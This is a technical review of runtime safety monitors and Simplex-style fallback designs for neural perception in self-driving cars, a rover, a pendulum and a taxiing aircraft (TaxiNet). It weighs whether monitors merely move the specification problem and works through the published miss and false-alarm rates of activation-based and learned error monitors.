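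The result supports the geometric proof, but it depends on the researchers' judgement in about 2% of cases. All the scenes were also in clear weather, where the proof's conditions are easiest to meet.

The second test used Baidu's Apollo 5.0 driving software in a simulator. The car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from a distance of 10 to 100 m, while the researchers removed the vehicle from the network's output. They compared this with runs in which the car braked fully from the first moment and runs in which Apollo drove alone, 2,400 runs in all. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes with Perception Simplex matched those of immediate full braking, as the theorem predicts. Above that speed, Perception Simplex had more collisions. Even immediate full braking does not always avoid a crash, since a car at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop and some runs began 10 m away.

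The guarantee applies when the network entirely misses an obstacle that is stationary or moving away. If a deer jumps into the road and the network detects it, the safety software leaves the decision to the network, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving or braking might cause a worse crash. The analysis also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, not the later steps of Depth Clustering, which filter noise and group points into objects.

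Perception Simplex works for obstacles because solid objects stick up from the road, so a slope-based detector can find them. It does not check where the lane is. The dangerous error in the toy example is a wrong offset from the line, and a slope-based detector cannot find a flat painted line. Bansal and colleagues say that extending the approach to other perception faults requires a verifiable algorithm for each.

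### Two-way cooperation

The safety software in Perception Simplex can only brake, and it treats everything nearby as equally dangerous. The vehicle can therefore stop for a car parked in the next lane if the network has missed it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these stops by letting information flow both ways between the network and the safety software.

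In one design, the safety software tells the planner about an obstacle before braking, and the planner proposes a new route. The car follows the new route if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The proof is short because every action the car takes either has passed the check or is the safe braking action.

The safety software also uses the network's lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. Designers of safety-critical systems normally forbid this kind of dependence, because a fault in the unverified part could then reach the verified part. Bansal and colleagues allow it only for outputs that neither feed the network's obstacle detector nor depend on it. Lane detection qualifies in their system because its output does not depend on the obstacle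 output. An image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector would not qualify, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the check on it.

If only obstacle detection fails, the car is provably as safe under Synergistic Simplex as under Perception Simplex. If lane detection fails as well, neither design gives a guarantee, and Synergistic Simplex is riskier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe half the time and misleads the safety software half the time, while an obstacle fault makes the plan unsafe 80% of the time. With both faults present, the risk is 50% under Perception Simplex, 70% under Synergistic Simplex, and 90% with no safety software.

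How much this matters depends on how often lane and obstacle detection fail together. In the main experiments, both use the same network and sensors, and darkness could affect both. The safety software might then place a stopped truck in the neighbouring lane and only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues rightly argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, much as it needs working brakes. But a driver can test the brakes before setting off, and the TaxiNet results show how much a network's accuracy can change with the light.

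The experiments in the CARLA driving simulator used a static obstacle that the network missed, with no other traffic, in clear daylight. Each system made ten runs per scenario.

| | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near own lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

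The car never hit the obstacle near the lane with any of the systems. Using lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven, though with ten runs the true completion rate with lane information could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either safety system and 10.5 seconds with the network alone. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safety systems stopped the car every time, and it never finished the route.

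The network in CARLA could not accept instructions from the safety software, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan, with a different planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone, so the benefit depends on how quickly the planner reacts. They report no nuPlan runs without the link for comparison. No experiment has used both directions at once.

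### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) presents two physical systems that use Simplex. Both run the neural network and the safety software in separate virtual machines on one chip, so that a crash or an attack on the network's side cannot easily reach the monitor.

The first system is a pendulum on a motor-driven arm. A small neural network keeps it upright, and the fallback is a standard linear controller. The monitor reads the two angles from encoders on the joints, calculates their speeds, and combines the four values into an instability index. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback is certain to recover. When the index reaches 1, the fallback takes over, and it returns control to the network when the index drops below 0.1. The monitor also checks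 that the network's latest output is recent, because a late command can be as harmful as a wrong one. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback brought it back, and the network resumed control.

Nesti and colleagues left out the Simplex rule's check of the predicted next state. Their monitor tests only the current state because computing time was short and their recoverable region was a cautious underestimate. They acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires the prediction, although no failure occurred in their experiments.

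The second system is a wheeled rover that drives a 20 m course through corridors. Its monitor reads three LiDAR distances, straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. As the rover gets closer to a wall or an obstacle, the monitor caps its speed first at 1.5 m/s and then at 1 m/s, and then stops it until a person confirms that it may continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one LiDAR cycle (100 ms). In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the rover's speed in the bends, and the rover reached the end without a collision.

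The rover's zones were set by experiment because its wheels slipped on the floor. The side zones were kept small because larger, more cautious ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor 2 m wide. The rover therefore has a tested safety envelope but no proven recoverable region.

Neither monitor uses camera images or data from inside a neural network. The pendulum has no camera. The rover uses its camera only to recognise a QR code at the end of the course, and its network steers using the same three LiDAR distances that the monitor reads. Nesti and colleagues chose LiDAR for the safety software because light and perspective affect camera images, and because distances estimated from those images are less accurate. They leave monitors of the network's own behaviour, such as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, to future work.

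## The objection that monitors only move the specification problem

Nesti and colleagues kept camera images out of both their monitors. A critic could cite that choice as evidence that monitors only move the specification problem, because a monitor that has to determine what a camera image shows faces the same difficulty as the network it monitors. Researchers have made parts of this argument in different papers.

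1. The proof that the closed loop is safe holds only while the perception assumption holds. For the toy aircraft, this means an error of at most 4 m.
2. Nobody can write down which camera images correspond to which states, so engineers have no specification against which to check the network.
3. To decide whether the assumption holds for the current image, a monitor has to judge whether the estimate fits the state that the image shows. This is the same question that nobody could specify in step 2.
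4. The monitor can rely on a proxy that has no proven link to the error. It can rely on a learned judge, which then needs a monitor of its own. Or it can measure the state independently, and then the network is not what makes the vehicle safe.
5. A monitor therefore only moves the specification problem, unless it makes the network irrelevant to safety.

Supporters of monitors accept step 1, which is why they build monitors. They have a reply to each of the other steps.

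### Where the premise comes from

The claim in step 2 goes back at least to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), which set the goal of AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of meeting mathematically specified requirements. Seshia, Desai and colleagues cite that paper in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey that grew out of discussions in early 2018, for the point that a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a network whose task mimics human perception.

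They contrast this with the specification of the whole vehicle, which can be precise. Their example is an automatic emergency brake, in which a network detects objects in camera images and a controller applies the brakes. The requirement for the whole system fits on one line:

G [vehicle moving ⇒ distance to object > Δ],

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. No comparable line exists for the network inside it.

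Some properties concern the network alone. Robustness requires similar outputs for two images that differ only slightly, and invariance requires, for example, that a car detector give the same answer wherever in the picture the car appears. These properties compare outputs with each other and don't determine which output is correct. A network that reports 0 m for every image satisfies both, but it would make the toy aircraft steer straight ahead, and a steady 2 m disturbance would push the aircraft off the strip at the fifth step.

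Seshia and colleagues propose a more meaningful kind of robustness that compares scenes instead of pixels. If two scenes s and s′ are similar, the network should give similar outputs for the images R(s) and R(s′), where R is the process that turns a scene into an image. But nobody can write R down, and they describe the work on it so far as very preliminary. Later studies replace the camera with learned image generators, which approximate R without specifying it.

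Verification researchers who propose remedies also accept the premise. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that perception networks lack formal specifications because developers usually train them on labelled data without any formal requirements. Miao and colleagues say the same of learned perception, and add that the boundary between where it works and where it fails is poorly characterised. Both groups want to verify such systems, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a critic's would be.

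However, the premise is stronger for some tasks than others. For a pedestrian detector, even the correct answer is hard to define, because someone has to decide whether a person on a scooter or a figure on a poster counts. For TaxiNet, a surveyor can measure the distance from the aircraft to the centre line, so the correct answer for any position is exact and only the description of the images is missing.

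### Assumptions that proofs leave unstated

Step 1 presumes that a proof states its perception assumption openly, which the survey by Li and colleagues found to be uncommon. They sorted the survey's 423 assumptions by subject, and some fell under more than one.

| Subject of the assumption | Share |
|---|---|
| Modelling: how the proof simplifies the system, and whether the model fits | 53.8% |
| External constraints: surroundings, people, faults, fixed tools | 19.0% |
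| Physical: dynamics, actuator limits, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety is the most common guarantee in these papers, at 27% of the total, but perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. The few assumptions about neural networks mostly concern properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Most proofs that involve a network treat it as one more mathematical function.

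One of the exceptions, a 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, has a usable assumption. It proves safety for a system that sometimes loses measurements, provided that at most k go missing in any m consecutive steps. A monitor can check this by counting because a missing measurement is easy to detect, whereas a wrong estimate from a camera looks like any other estimate.

The survey counts only what papers state, and an author may have checked an assumption without mentioning it. Li and colleagues also warn that their broadest heading, system abstraction, may include some perception assumptions, that their sample probably under-represents perception research, and that page limits may explain some omissions. The figures therefore show little about deployed vehicles, though they do show that many published proofs give an engineer no perception assumption to monitor.

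### Proxy, judge or measurement

Activation patterns are the clearest example of a proxy, since experiments have to establish their link to the error. Calibrated probabilities rely on a different proxy, the similarity of current conditions to the calibration data. An engineer can test whether conditions have shifted away from those data, but that test is another monitor and misses some shifts.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which is about checking networks before deployment, uses a learned judge. An engineer trains a *specification network* for a narrow task, such as recognising one kind of object, and writes the requirement in terms of its output. For example, the steering network might be required to brake whenever the specification network detects a person ahead. The method depends on adequate specification networks, which the paper suggests companies could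 share in public repositories, or regulators and certifiers such as Germany's TÜV could provide. A regulator or certifier could vouch for a specification network, but it would face the same problem in establishing that the network is right.

Miao and colleagues use a second neural network to check the perception network's estimate while the vehicle is moving. The second network returns a set of states that the car might really be in, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. The researchers prove that the car stays safe as long as the set always contains the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

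They tried the method on 54 simulated cruise-control scenarios, most in deliberately harsh fog and rain. With ordinary perception, 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of these safe. In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the set. They add that any method that learns the set from data would have the same weakness.

This is the regress that the critic predicts, because an unproved premise about the second network has replaced the one about the first. But the number of unsafe scenarios fell from 45 to 12, though average driving time rose by 2.8%. A monitor can be useful without a proof. If a network and its monitor each fail on one image in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on one image in 10,000. That calculation wouldn't hold if, for example, fog caused both to fail on the same images.

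When the monitor uses an independent measurement, the critic's point follows from arithmetic. Suppose the toy aircraft carries an instrument that is never off by more than r metres, and the monitor compares its reading with the network's estimate. To guarantee that the estimate is within 4 m of the truth, the monitor must accept it only if the two agree to within 4 − r metres. This is possible only if r is at most 4. An instrument that accurate already satisfies the perception assumption, so the controller could steer by it and the proof would still hold.

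### A specification without images

The reply to step 2 is that a specification doesn't have to match images to states, which nobody can do. Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a specification for TaxiNet from the controller and the vehicle alone. In the coarsest version of their model, the aircraft is in one of three bands and has one of three headings, which gives nine possible estimates. One resulting rule is that when the aircraft is in the right-hand band and turned to the right, the network must report one of three listed combinations of band and heading, all of which make the controller turn left. The rule doesn't refer to pixels, lanes or weather.

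This goes beyond the work that existed when researchers first stated the premise. Seshia and colleagues had also derived constraints from the requirement for the whole system, but they described these as a guide to finding counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. The TaxiNet rules do specify the network, and an industrial partner uses them to help define its requirements. The rules also come from a full assumption that is exact within the model, so in the model a network that meets the assumption keeps the aircraft safe and one that doesn't can cause a failure.

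This reply defeats the whole objection only if the rules can be applied during operation. Each rule begins with a condition on the true state, such as "the aircraft is in the right-hand band". Test images come with that information, but an aircraft on the taxiway may not have it. The reply therefore works against step 2 in design and testing, but during operation the critic can still rely on step 3, unless the estimates alone are enough to apply the rules.

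### Only dangerous errors matter

Step 3 assumes that the monitor has to determine whether the estimate is right. A defender can answer that the monitor only has to determine whether the estimate is dangerous, which is easier. Seshia and colleagues themselves write that "Not all misclassifications are equally important."

When the toy network outputs 1.5 m, the estimate is harmless under the largest correct contract for every true offset from −5.25 to 6.75 m. The monitor only has to detect whether the aircraft is more than 6.75 m to the right of the line or more than 5.25 m to the left, without locating it within that range.

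TaxiNet tolerates some surprisingly bad errors in the same way. When the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing straight ahead, six of the nine possible estimates keep it safe. One of those six places it in the left-hand band, turned to the right. Both the position and the heading are wrong, but the controller responds by going straight on. Only the three estimates that would make the aircraft turn right are dangerous.

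The reply succeeds if some signal available on board separates the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. The network's estimate alone can't separate them, because an accurate network would also report 1.5 m for an aircraft 1.5 m from the line. So the monitoring problem is narrower than assumed in step 3, but solving it still requires information about the true state.

### A crude check that someone can verify

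A defender can reply that the list of options in step 4 leaves out the most useful one. The obstacle detector in Perception Simplex does little enough that an engineer can verify it, and its link to the danger can be proved geometrically under stated conditions. It is neither learned nor a full measurement of the state.

The toy aircraft can have such a check too. Suppose two cables buried 4 m to either side of the centre line let the aircraft detect which of three zones it is in: left, middle or right. The monitor then applies two rules:

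- In the middle zone, it accepts any correction of up to 2 m in either direction.
- In the right zone, it accepts any correction to the left of between 2 and 10 m, and the reverse in the left zone.

In the middle zone, the offset after the correction is at most 4 + 2 = 6 m. In the right zone, an aircraft at 8 m ends up at 6 m or less, and one at 4 m ends up no more than 6 m to the left. The disturbance adds at most 2 m, so the aircraft stays on the strip whatever the network reports, provided that the system replaces any correction the monitor rejects with a fixed one from the permitted range.

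The critic is right that the network contributes nothing to safety here, since the aircraft could keep to the strip by steering on the cables alone. But it could then drift up to 6 m from the line. With an accurate network, an aircraft that starts on the line can correct its offset fully at every step and stay within 2 m, and the monitor would never intervene. Supporters of the Simplex architecture regard this division of labour, with the cables ensuring safety and the network improving accuracy, as the purpose of the design, so they accept the second half of step 4 as a correct description but not as a criticism.

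This reply works only if staying safe requires much less information than driving well and a simple sensor can supply that information. Solid obstacles meet both conditions in clear weather. A painted taxiway line doesn't, unless something a simple sensor can detect is installed in the pavement. The check also depends on assumptions, such as that laser beams return from whatever they hit. The monitor therefore does move the specification problem, but to a short statement about physics that engineers can test in rain and fog.

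### One number instead of a whole network

The last reply is that the problem has moved, but the word "only" in step 5 is wrong, because a stated bound gives testers a criterion they lacked before. Miao and colleagues write that with reasonable error bounds "a whole arsenal of tools would become available" for design and analysis. A specification derived from the controller also makes the test fairer. Păsăreanu and colleagues count any estimate the loop can tolerate as a pass, instead of requiring the network to match the true state.

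Supporting a strong claim takes a lot of testing. At ten images a second, an aircraft that taxis for ten minutes takes 6,000 images. To keep the chance of any violation below 1%, the violation rate has to be below about one in 600,000. If a tester sees no violations in n independent images, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so this claim requires about 1.8 million images. Boeing's 11,108 images, even if the network had handled all of them within the bound, would support only a rate below about one in 3,700. Images taken on the same afternoon share the same light and shadows, so they provide less evidence than independent ones.

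Li and colleagues recommend a form for reporting such results:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here Ω is the randomness in operating the vehicle, and D is the randomness in collecting the data. If engineers repeated the data collection many times, in at least a share 1 − δ of the repetitions the guarantee would hold on at least a share 1 − α of runs. The reply succeeds if the test images represent the conditions of use and a share below 100% is good enough. A stated bound makes both conditions explicit, which is an improvement over an untested network, but they quickly become harder to meet as α shrinks.

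### Four questions of fact

The dispute now depends on four questions that argument alone can't answer:

1. Do familiar activations usually go with correct outputs? If they do, the best-known proxy has an empirical link to the error, though not a proven one.
2. Can a monitor check the error bound without knowing the true state? The replies to steps 2 and 3 both fall short in operation unless it can.
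3. How much of the safety guarantee survives when the monitor misses a violation or raises its alarm late? If a missed or late alarm rarely leads to an accident, an imperfect monitor is worth having even though the critic's logic is sound.
4. What will an aviation authority accept as evidence? If it accepts a verified check and a fallback in place of evidence about the network, moving the problem has a practical value that the objection overlooks.

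## Do familiar activations mean a correct output?

The 2018 digit network is right about 99.0% of the time on images that pass the activation monitor, compared with 98.8% without the monitor. Outputs with familiar activations are usually correct, but so are almost all of this network's outputs. A safety argument depends more on how many of the wrong outputs come with familiar activations, because the monitor misses those errors.

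### How a wrong output can look familiar

Suppose the last layer of a small network has two ReLU neurons with values a and b, and the network estimates an aircraft's offset from a line as 3a − 2b metres. The activations (1, 1) and (4, 1) share the pattern 11, because the pattern records only whether each neuron is active, but the network reports 1 m for the first and 10 m for the second. If the aircraft is 1 m from the line and glare on the lens raises a from 1 to 4, the estimate is off by 9 m and the pattern doesn't change.

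A box monitor would catch this error if, for example, a never exceeded 2 on the training images. If the training images cover values from 0 to 4 for both neurons, the box accepts activations that produce estimates anywhere from −8 to 12 m, a range wider than the strip.

Confidence can grow within a pattern too. Suppose the activations a and b are a classifier's scores for "left" and "right". Softmax gives "left" a probability of 55% when (a, b) is (1.2, 1) and 88% when it is (12, 10). The pattern is 11 in both cases, so a confident wrong answer can have the same familiar pattern as a hesitant right one.

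The monitor also inherits the network's learned mistakes. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2025) shows a network that labels a picture of a baseball correctly while responding mainly to the background. A monitor built on that network would store those activations as an example of a correct output. The network could then mislabel a different object in front of a similar background without triggering an alarm.

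TaxiNet may have a weakness of this kind. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a simulated morning run in which a painted marking causes the network to steer the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a patch, the aircraft completed its run. The network has learned to follow paint on a runway, so its late layers may respond to the wrong marking much as they do to the centre line. This is a guess, because the researchers studied the aircraft's path, not the network's activations.

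Engineers can make the problem worse by raising γ, watching fewer neurons or drawing a single box around two clusters, because each makes more images look familiar to the monitor. An attacker can also construct inputs that look familiar, and good results on natural images don't show that the monitor would catch them.

### Counting the missed errors on the digit network

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* reports the share of images that triggered an alarm and the share of those images that the network had misclassified. It doesn't report the share of errors that triggered an alarm, but this can be calculated from its figures. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, or 119 in every 10,000. At γ = 2, the monitor raised an alarm on 0.6% of images, or 60 in every 10,000, and 31.66% of those, about 19, were misclassified. The monitor therefore flagged about 19 of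 every 119 errors and treated the other 100 as familiar.

| Setting | Alarms per 10,000 images | Errors caught | Errors that pass as familiar | Error rate among images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 0 | 119 (100%) | 1.19% |
| γ = 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 (31%) | 0.40% |
| γ = 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 (63%) | 0.77% |
| γ = 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 (84%) | 1.01% |

An alarm at γ = 2 is informative, since the network is about 27 times as likely to be wrong when the monitor raises one as it is on average. The absence of an alarm is very little evidence that the output is correct. The recommended way of choosing γ contributes to this, because the engineer raises γ until an alarm is also a fair sign of a wrong answer, and each increase makes alarms more reliable but lets more errors through undetected.

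The strictest setting catches about two thirds of the errors, but 684 of its 766 alarms are false. At that rate, a vehicle that processes ten images a second would get a false alarm roughly every second and a half.

The monitor was designed for inputs unlike the training data, but the validation images come from the same collection as the training images, and few of them are very unfamiliar. The test therefore doesn't show the monitor at its best. The result still shows that a network makes many of its mistakes on ordinary images, and that the monitor misses most of those mistakes at the setting with the fewest false alarms.

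### TaxiNet's guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a check on TaxiNet's neurons that looks for activations associated with large errors, rather than storing those associated with correct outputs. They took 5,554 images with known position and heading and marked those where the network's estimate was off by more than 1 m or more than 5 degrees. A learning program then searched the 160 neurons in the network's three dense layers for rules that pick out the marked images.

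One rule sets eight limits on neuron values. It matched 755 of the 5,554 images, and the network had made a large error on all 755. Păsăreanu and colleagues kept the rules that covered enough images and applied them to Boeing's 11,108 images. The guard rejected 1,983 and passed the other 9,125.

Without the guard, the network puts the heading in the wrong class for 3,333 images. With it, 2,190 of those errors remain, so about two thirds pass. The published counts also show which errors the guard catches:

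| True heading | Network's estimate | Errors without the guard | Errors that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | turned left | 2,139 | 1,388 (65%) |
| Turned right | straight | 744 | 512 (69%) |
| Turned right | turned left | 211 | 76 (36%) |
| Straight | turned right | 148 | 125 (84%) |
| Turned left | straight | 91 | 89 (98%) |
| All | | 3,333 | 2,190 (66%) |

The guard worked best on the worst error, in which the network classifies a right turn as a left turn. It was nearly useless when the network classified a left turn as straight. It also rejected 840 images whose heading the network had classified correctly, about 11% of all such images.

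These counts are an imperfect measure of the rules, which target a different kind of error. The class "straight" is about 23 degrees wide, so an estimate can be 6 degrees off and stay in the right class, or 2 degrees off and land in the wrong one. Class errors still matter because the controller in the closed-loop analysis acts on classes. For the errors the rules target, the guard reduced the mean from 1.185 to 1.07 m and from 7.86 to 6.39 degrees. Both means are still above the limits of 1 m and 5 degrees, so many of the images that pass probably still have errors above those limits.

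When a rule matches, the system in the analysis takes another picture, and it gives up after ten matches in a row. If each picture had an independent 17.9% chance of a match, ten in a row would happen about once in 30 million attempts. A real aircraft would probably give up more often, because whatever triggered the rule, such as a shadow across the markings, is likely to be in the next picture too.

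### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Familiarity monitors are a form of *out-of-distribution detection*, which tries to reject inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong goal for a safety monitor. They propose *out-of-model-scope detection*, in which the monitor should reject exactly those inputs that the network gets wrong. The scope of a network f is the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the correct answer.

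A network can be right about an unfamiliar image, in which case an alarm is false. In one example, a network classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 80.4% after researchers brightened them. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would discard about four right answers for each wrong one. The network can also be wrong about an image that resembles its training data. Guérin and colleagues call these in-distribution errors, and even a perfect out-of-distribution detector misses all of them.

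To measure how much this matters, the researchers used three collections of small photographs as the familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new kinds of object, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three with pictures altered on purpose to cause errors. Testing each pairing on two network designs gave 54 test cases. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that never misjudges familiarity and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

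New kinds of object were the easiest case, since the network is always wrong about an object that fits none of its classes. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median test, and it missed more in the other two groups.

The 7% is generous because these tests contain a large share of unfamiliar images. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images, and every output on an unfamiliar image counts as an error. With 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, the network makes 10,630 errors and the perfect detector catches 94% of them. If only 100 images in 10,000 are unfamiliar, which seems closer to ordinary driving, the detector catches 100 of about 724 errors, or 14%. These figures are illustrative calculations, not results from the study, but they show how a monitor can detect new kinds of object very well and still catch few of the errors a vehicle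 makes on a normal day.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the goal. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues detected the largest share of the network's errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A simplified version with one box per class caught 75% of the errors on average, and 68% of its alarms were justified. Building the boxes only from training images that the network had classified correctly raised the share of errors caught to 77% and barely changed the share of justified alarms. This improvement is small but consistent across the test cases, and it supports the 2018 monitor's use of only correctly classified images.

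Unfamiliar activations also don't always mean that the input is unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods based on a network's internal features wrongly treat a large distance from the training data as proof that the input comes from a different source. It concludes that the resulting errors can't be removed, and that larger models and more training data don't solve the problem. A safety monitor based on familiarity needs the activations to indicate whether the input is familiar, and the input's familiarity to indicate whether the output is correct.

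### Predicting errors directly

An engineer who accepts this criticism can train a second model on examples of the network's mistakes. *TRIM* does this for a detector that finds road users in laser scans, and also tests a plain familiarity measure on the same data. In 918 of the 6,019 test scans, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead, which reaches 50 m in front of the car and 5.5 m to either side.

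The familiarity measure compares a scan's activation statistics with the 50 most similar training scans in which the detector missed nothing. In random pairs of one scan with a miss and one without, the scan with the miss is further from the training data 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The learned monitor, which uses four consecutive scans, reaches 70.4%. The detector's confidence reaches only 43.6%, probably because scenes with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which raises the top score.

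The learned monitor's false alarms show what 70.4% means in practice. The last column is arithmetic from the published rates.

| Scans with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms among scans without a miss | Alarms among all scans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 28% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 55% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 79% |

To catch 95% of these misses, a vehicle that stopped at every alarm would have to stop for four out of five scans. *TRIM* therefore presents the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not a safety guarantee on its own.

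Han and Zhang tried using a larger model, which they call a mentor, to predict whether a classifier will get an image wrong. The mentor receives the same image as the classifier. They trained it on slightly altered images near the boundary between right and wrong answers, then tested it on ordinary, corrupted and deliberately altered photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Their measure is the average of the share of correct answers that the predictor labels correct and the share of errors that it labels errors, so random guessing gives 50%.

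| Predictor | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the class in the network's features | 51.8% |
| Highest class probability | 65.1% |
| Best earlier learned predictor | 66.7% |
| Han and Zhang's mentor | 70.4% |

The distance measure is the most similar to an activation monitor, and it barely beats chance. It uses only the distance from one centre per class, which is cruder than a set of patterns or boxes, so the result doesn't establish how well monitors that use those would perform.

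The mentor is better, but 70% isn't enough when errors are rare. Suppose it recognised 70% of errors and 70% of correct answers for a network that is wrong on one image in 100. Out of 10,000 images, it would catch 70 of the 100 errors and raise 2,970 false alarms.

Han and Zhang also found that a mentor trained on the mistakes of one network design predicted the mistakes of another about as well. They take this as evidence that the two designs make similar errors when they learn from the same data. This makes a mentor easier to reuse, but it also makes a second network less useful as an independent check on the first.

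Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, reports a much higher score for a monitor that reads activations. The monitor treats the activations at five depths of a network as a signal and feeds the signal's frequencies and other summaries to a small learned detector. The test network classifies ordinary photographs into ten classes with 94% accuracy. On the pairwise measure used for *TRIM*, the monitor averaged 79.0%, while most of the older methods scored between 50% and 56%.

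The average covers three training runs that differ only in their random starting point. They scored 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%, so one of the three monitors did no better than chance. On a smaller network, the score was 51.9%. Removing the frequency analysis raised the first run's score from 90.9% to 95.8%, which casts doubt on the explanation in the paper's title. Arunan J, the independent researcher who wrote the paper alone, cautions that the two versions trained for different lengths of time. The detector also learned from errors in the same validation set that supplied the test cases, which may have raised the scores. Arunan J acknowledges that training is unstable and says the method falls short of what high-stakes use would need. For now, the results mainly justify repeating the experiment.

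A monitor can also predict errors from the conditions instead of the activations. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that learns readable rules linking the weather, scene, time of day and image qualities such as brightness to the chance that an object detector misses something. They call it a fuzzy monitor because an image can partly belong to a set of conditions. They compared it with a monitor that raises alarms at random and with three standard classifiers trained on the same conditions, using driving images held out of training.

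The comparison first counted all misses, then only the dangerous ones, where the detector overlooked a stopped car directly ahead. Each figure is a share of all the test images.

| Monitor | Misses caught | False alarms | Dangerous misses caught | False alarms when only dangerous misses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 23.6% | 0.15% | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 20.8% | 0.22% | 39.1% |
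| Decision tree | 19.3% | 20.6% | 0.11% | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.48% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, although Salvi and colleagues claim in the abstract that it increased safety more than other monitors did. They attribute the low gain to having already restricted the detector to conditions in which it works well. The neural network caught most of the dangerous misses, but it raised an alarm on three out of four images. There were only around a dozen dangerous misses, so different results on one or two would change the ranking.

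The larger figures also need care. The detector makes the same mistakes whichever monitor is running, so the misses caught and the misses let through should add up to the same total for each monitor, but the published totals range from 39.6% to 47.5% of images. The safest reading is that knowing the driving conditions didn't let any of these monitors clearly outperform a random one.

Many wrong estimates do no harm, so Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, label an image as a failure only if the aircraft will leave the runway when it starts from the position and heading at which the image was taken. They approximate the set of all such positions and headings for TaxiNet's controller, at three times of day and under clear and overcast skies. They then train the second model, a classifier, to recognise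 images taken from inside that set.

They report that this classifier identifies failures better than detectors that learn from the size of the network's error or rely on its uncertainty. They also use conformal prediction to guarantee that the classifier catches at least a minimum share of failures. Like the other calibrated figures, this guarantee depends on the simulator that produced the images. The approach suits a closed loop better than a familiarity check does, because the label already accounts for what the controller will do with the estimate.

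### What a partial filter is worth

Supporters can accept all of these miss rates and still defend the monitors, because a filter that removes some errors and few correct outputs improves the vehicle's estimates on average. On the digit network at γ = 0, the error rate among accepted images is a third of the rate without the monitor. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* does not propose the monitor as the only safeguard, and suggests using its alarms to decide when the component that combines several sensors should give the network less weight.

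Păsăreanu and colleagues make the argument for the closed loop, and their Markov chain for TaxiNet supports it. By the same hand calculation as before, the guard lowers the chance of leaving the taxiway within four steps from about 0.9% to about 0.4%, and the chance of turning too far from about 1.7% to about 0.8%. It more than halves both risks even though it lets two thirds of the heading errors pass. The risk figures are approximate because the published position counts with the guard don't add up exactly.

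A single error rarely takes the aircraft off the taxiway. Starting from the centre line, it is most likely to leave through a wrong turn to the right, followed by two steps in which the controller fails to turn back. The guard lowers the chance of these three mistakes by about 11%, 25% and 35%, so the chance of all three together falls to 0.89 × 0.75 × 0.65, or about 43% of what it was.

This is a good argument for installing such a guard, but it doesn't restore the proof, because many errors still pass. The gain would probably also shrink if a misleading marking stayed in view, because an error that passes the guard once is then likely to pass again, so the three reductions would no longer multiply.

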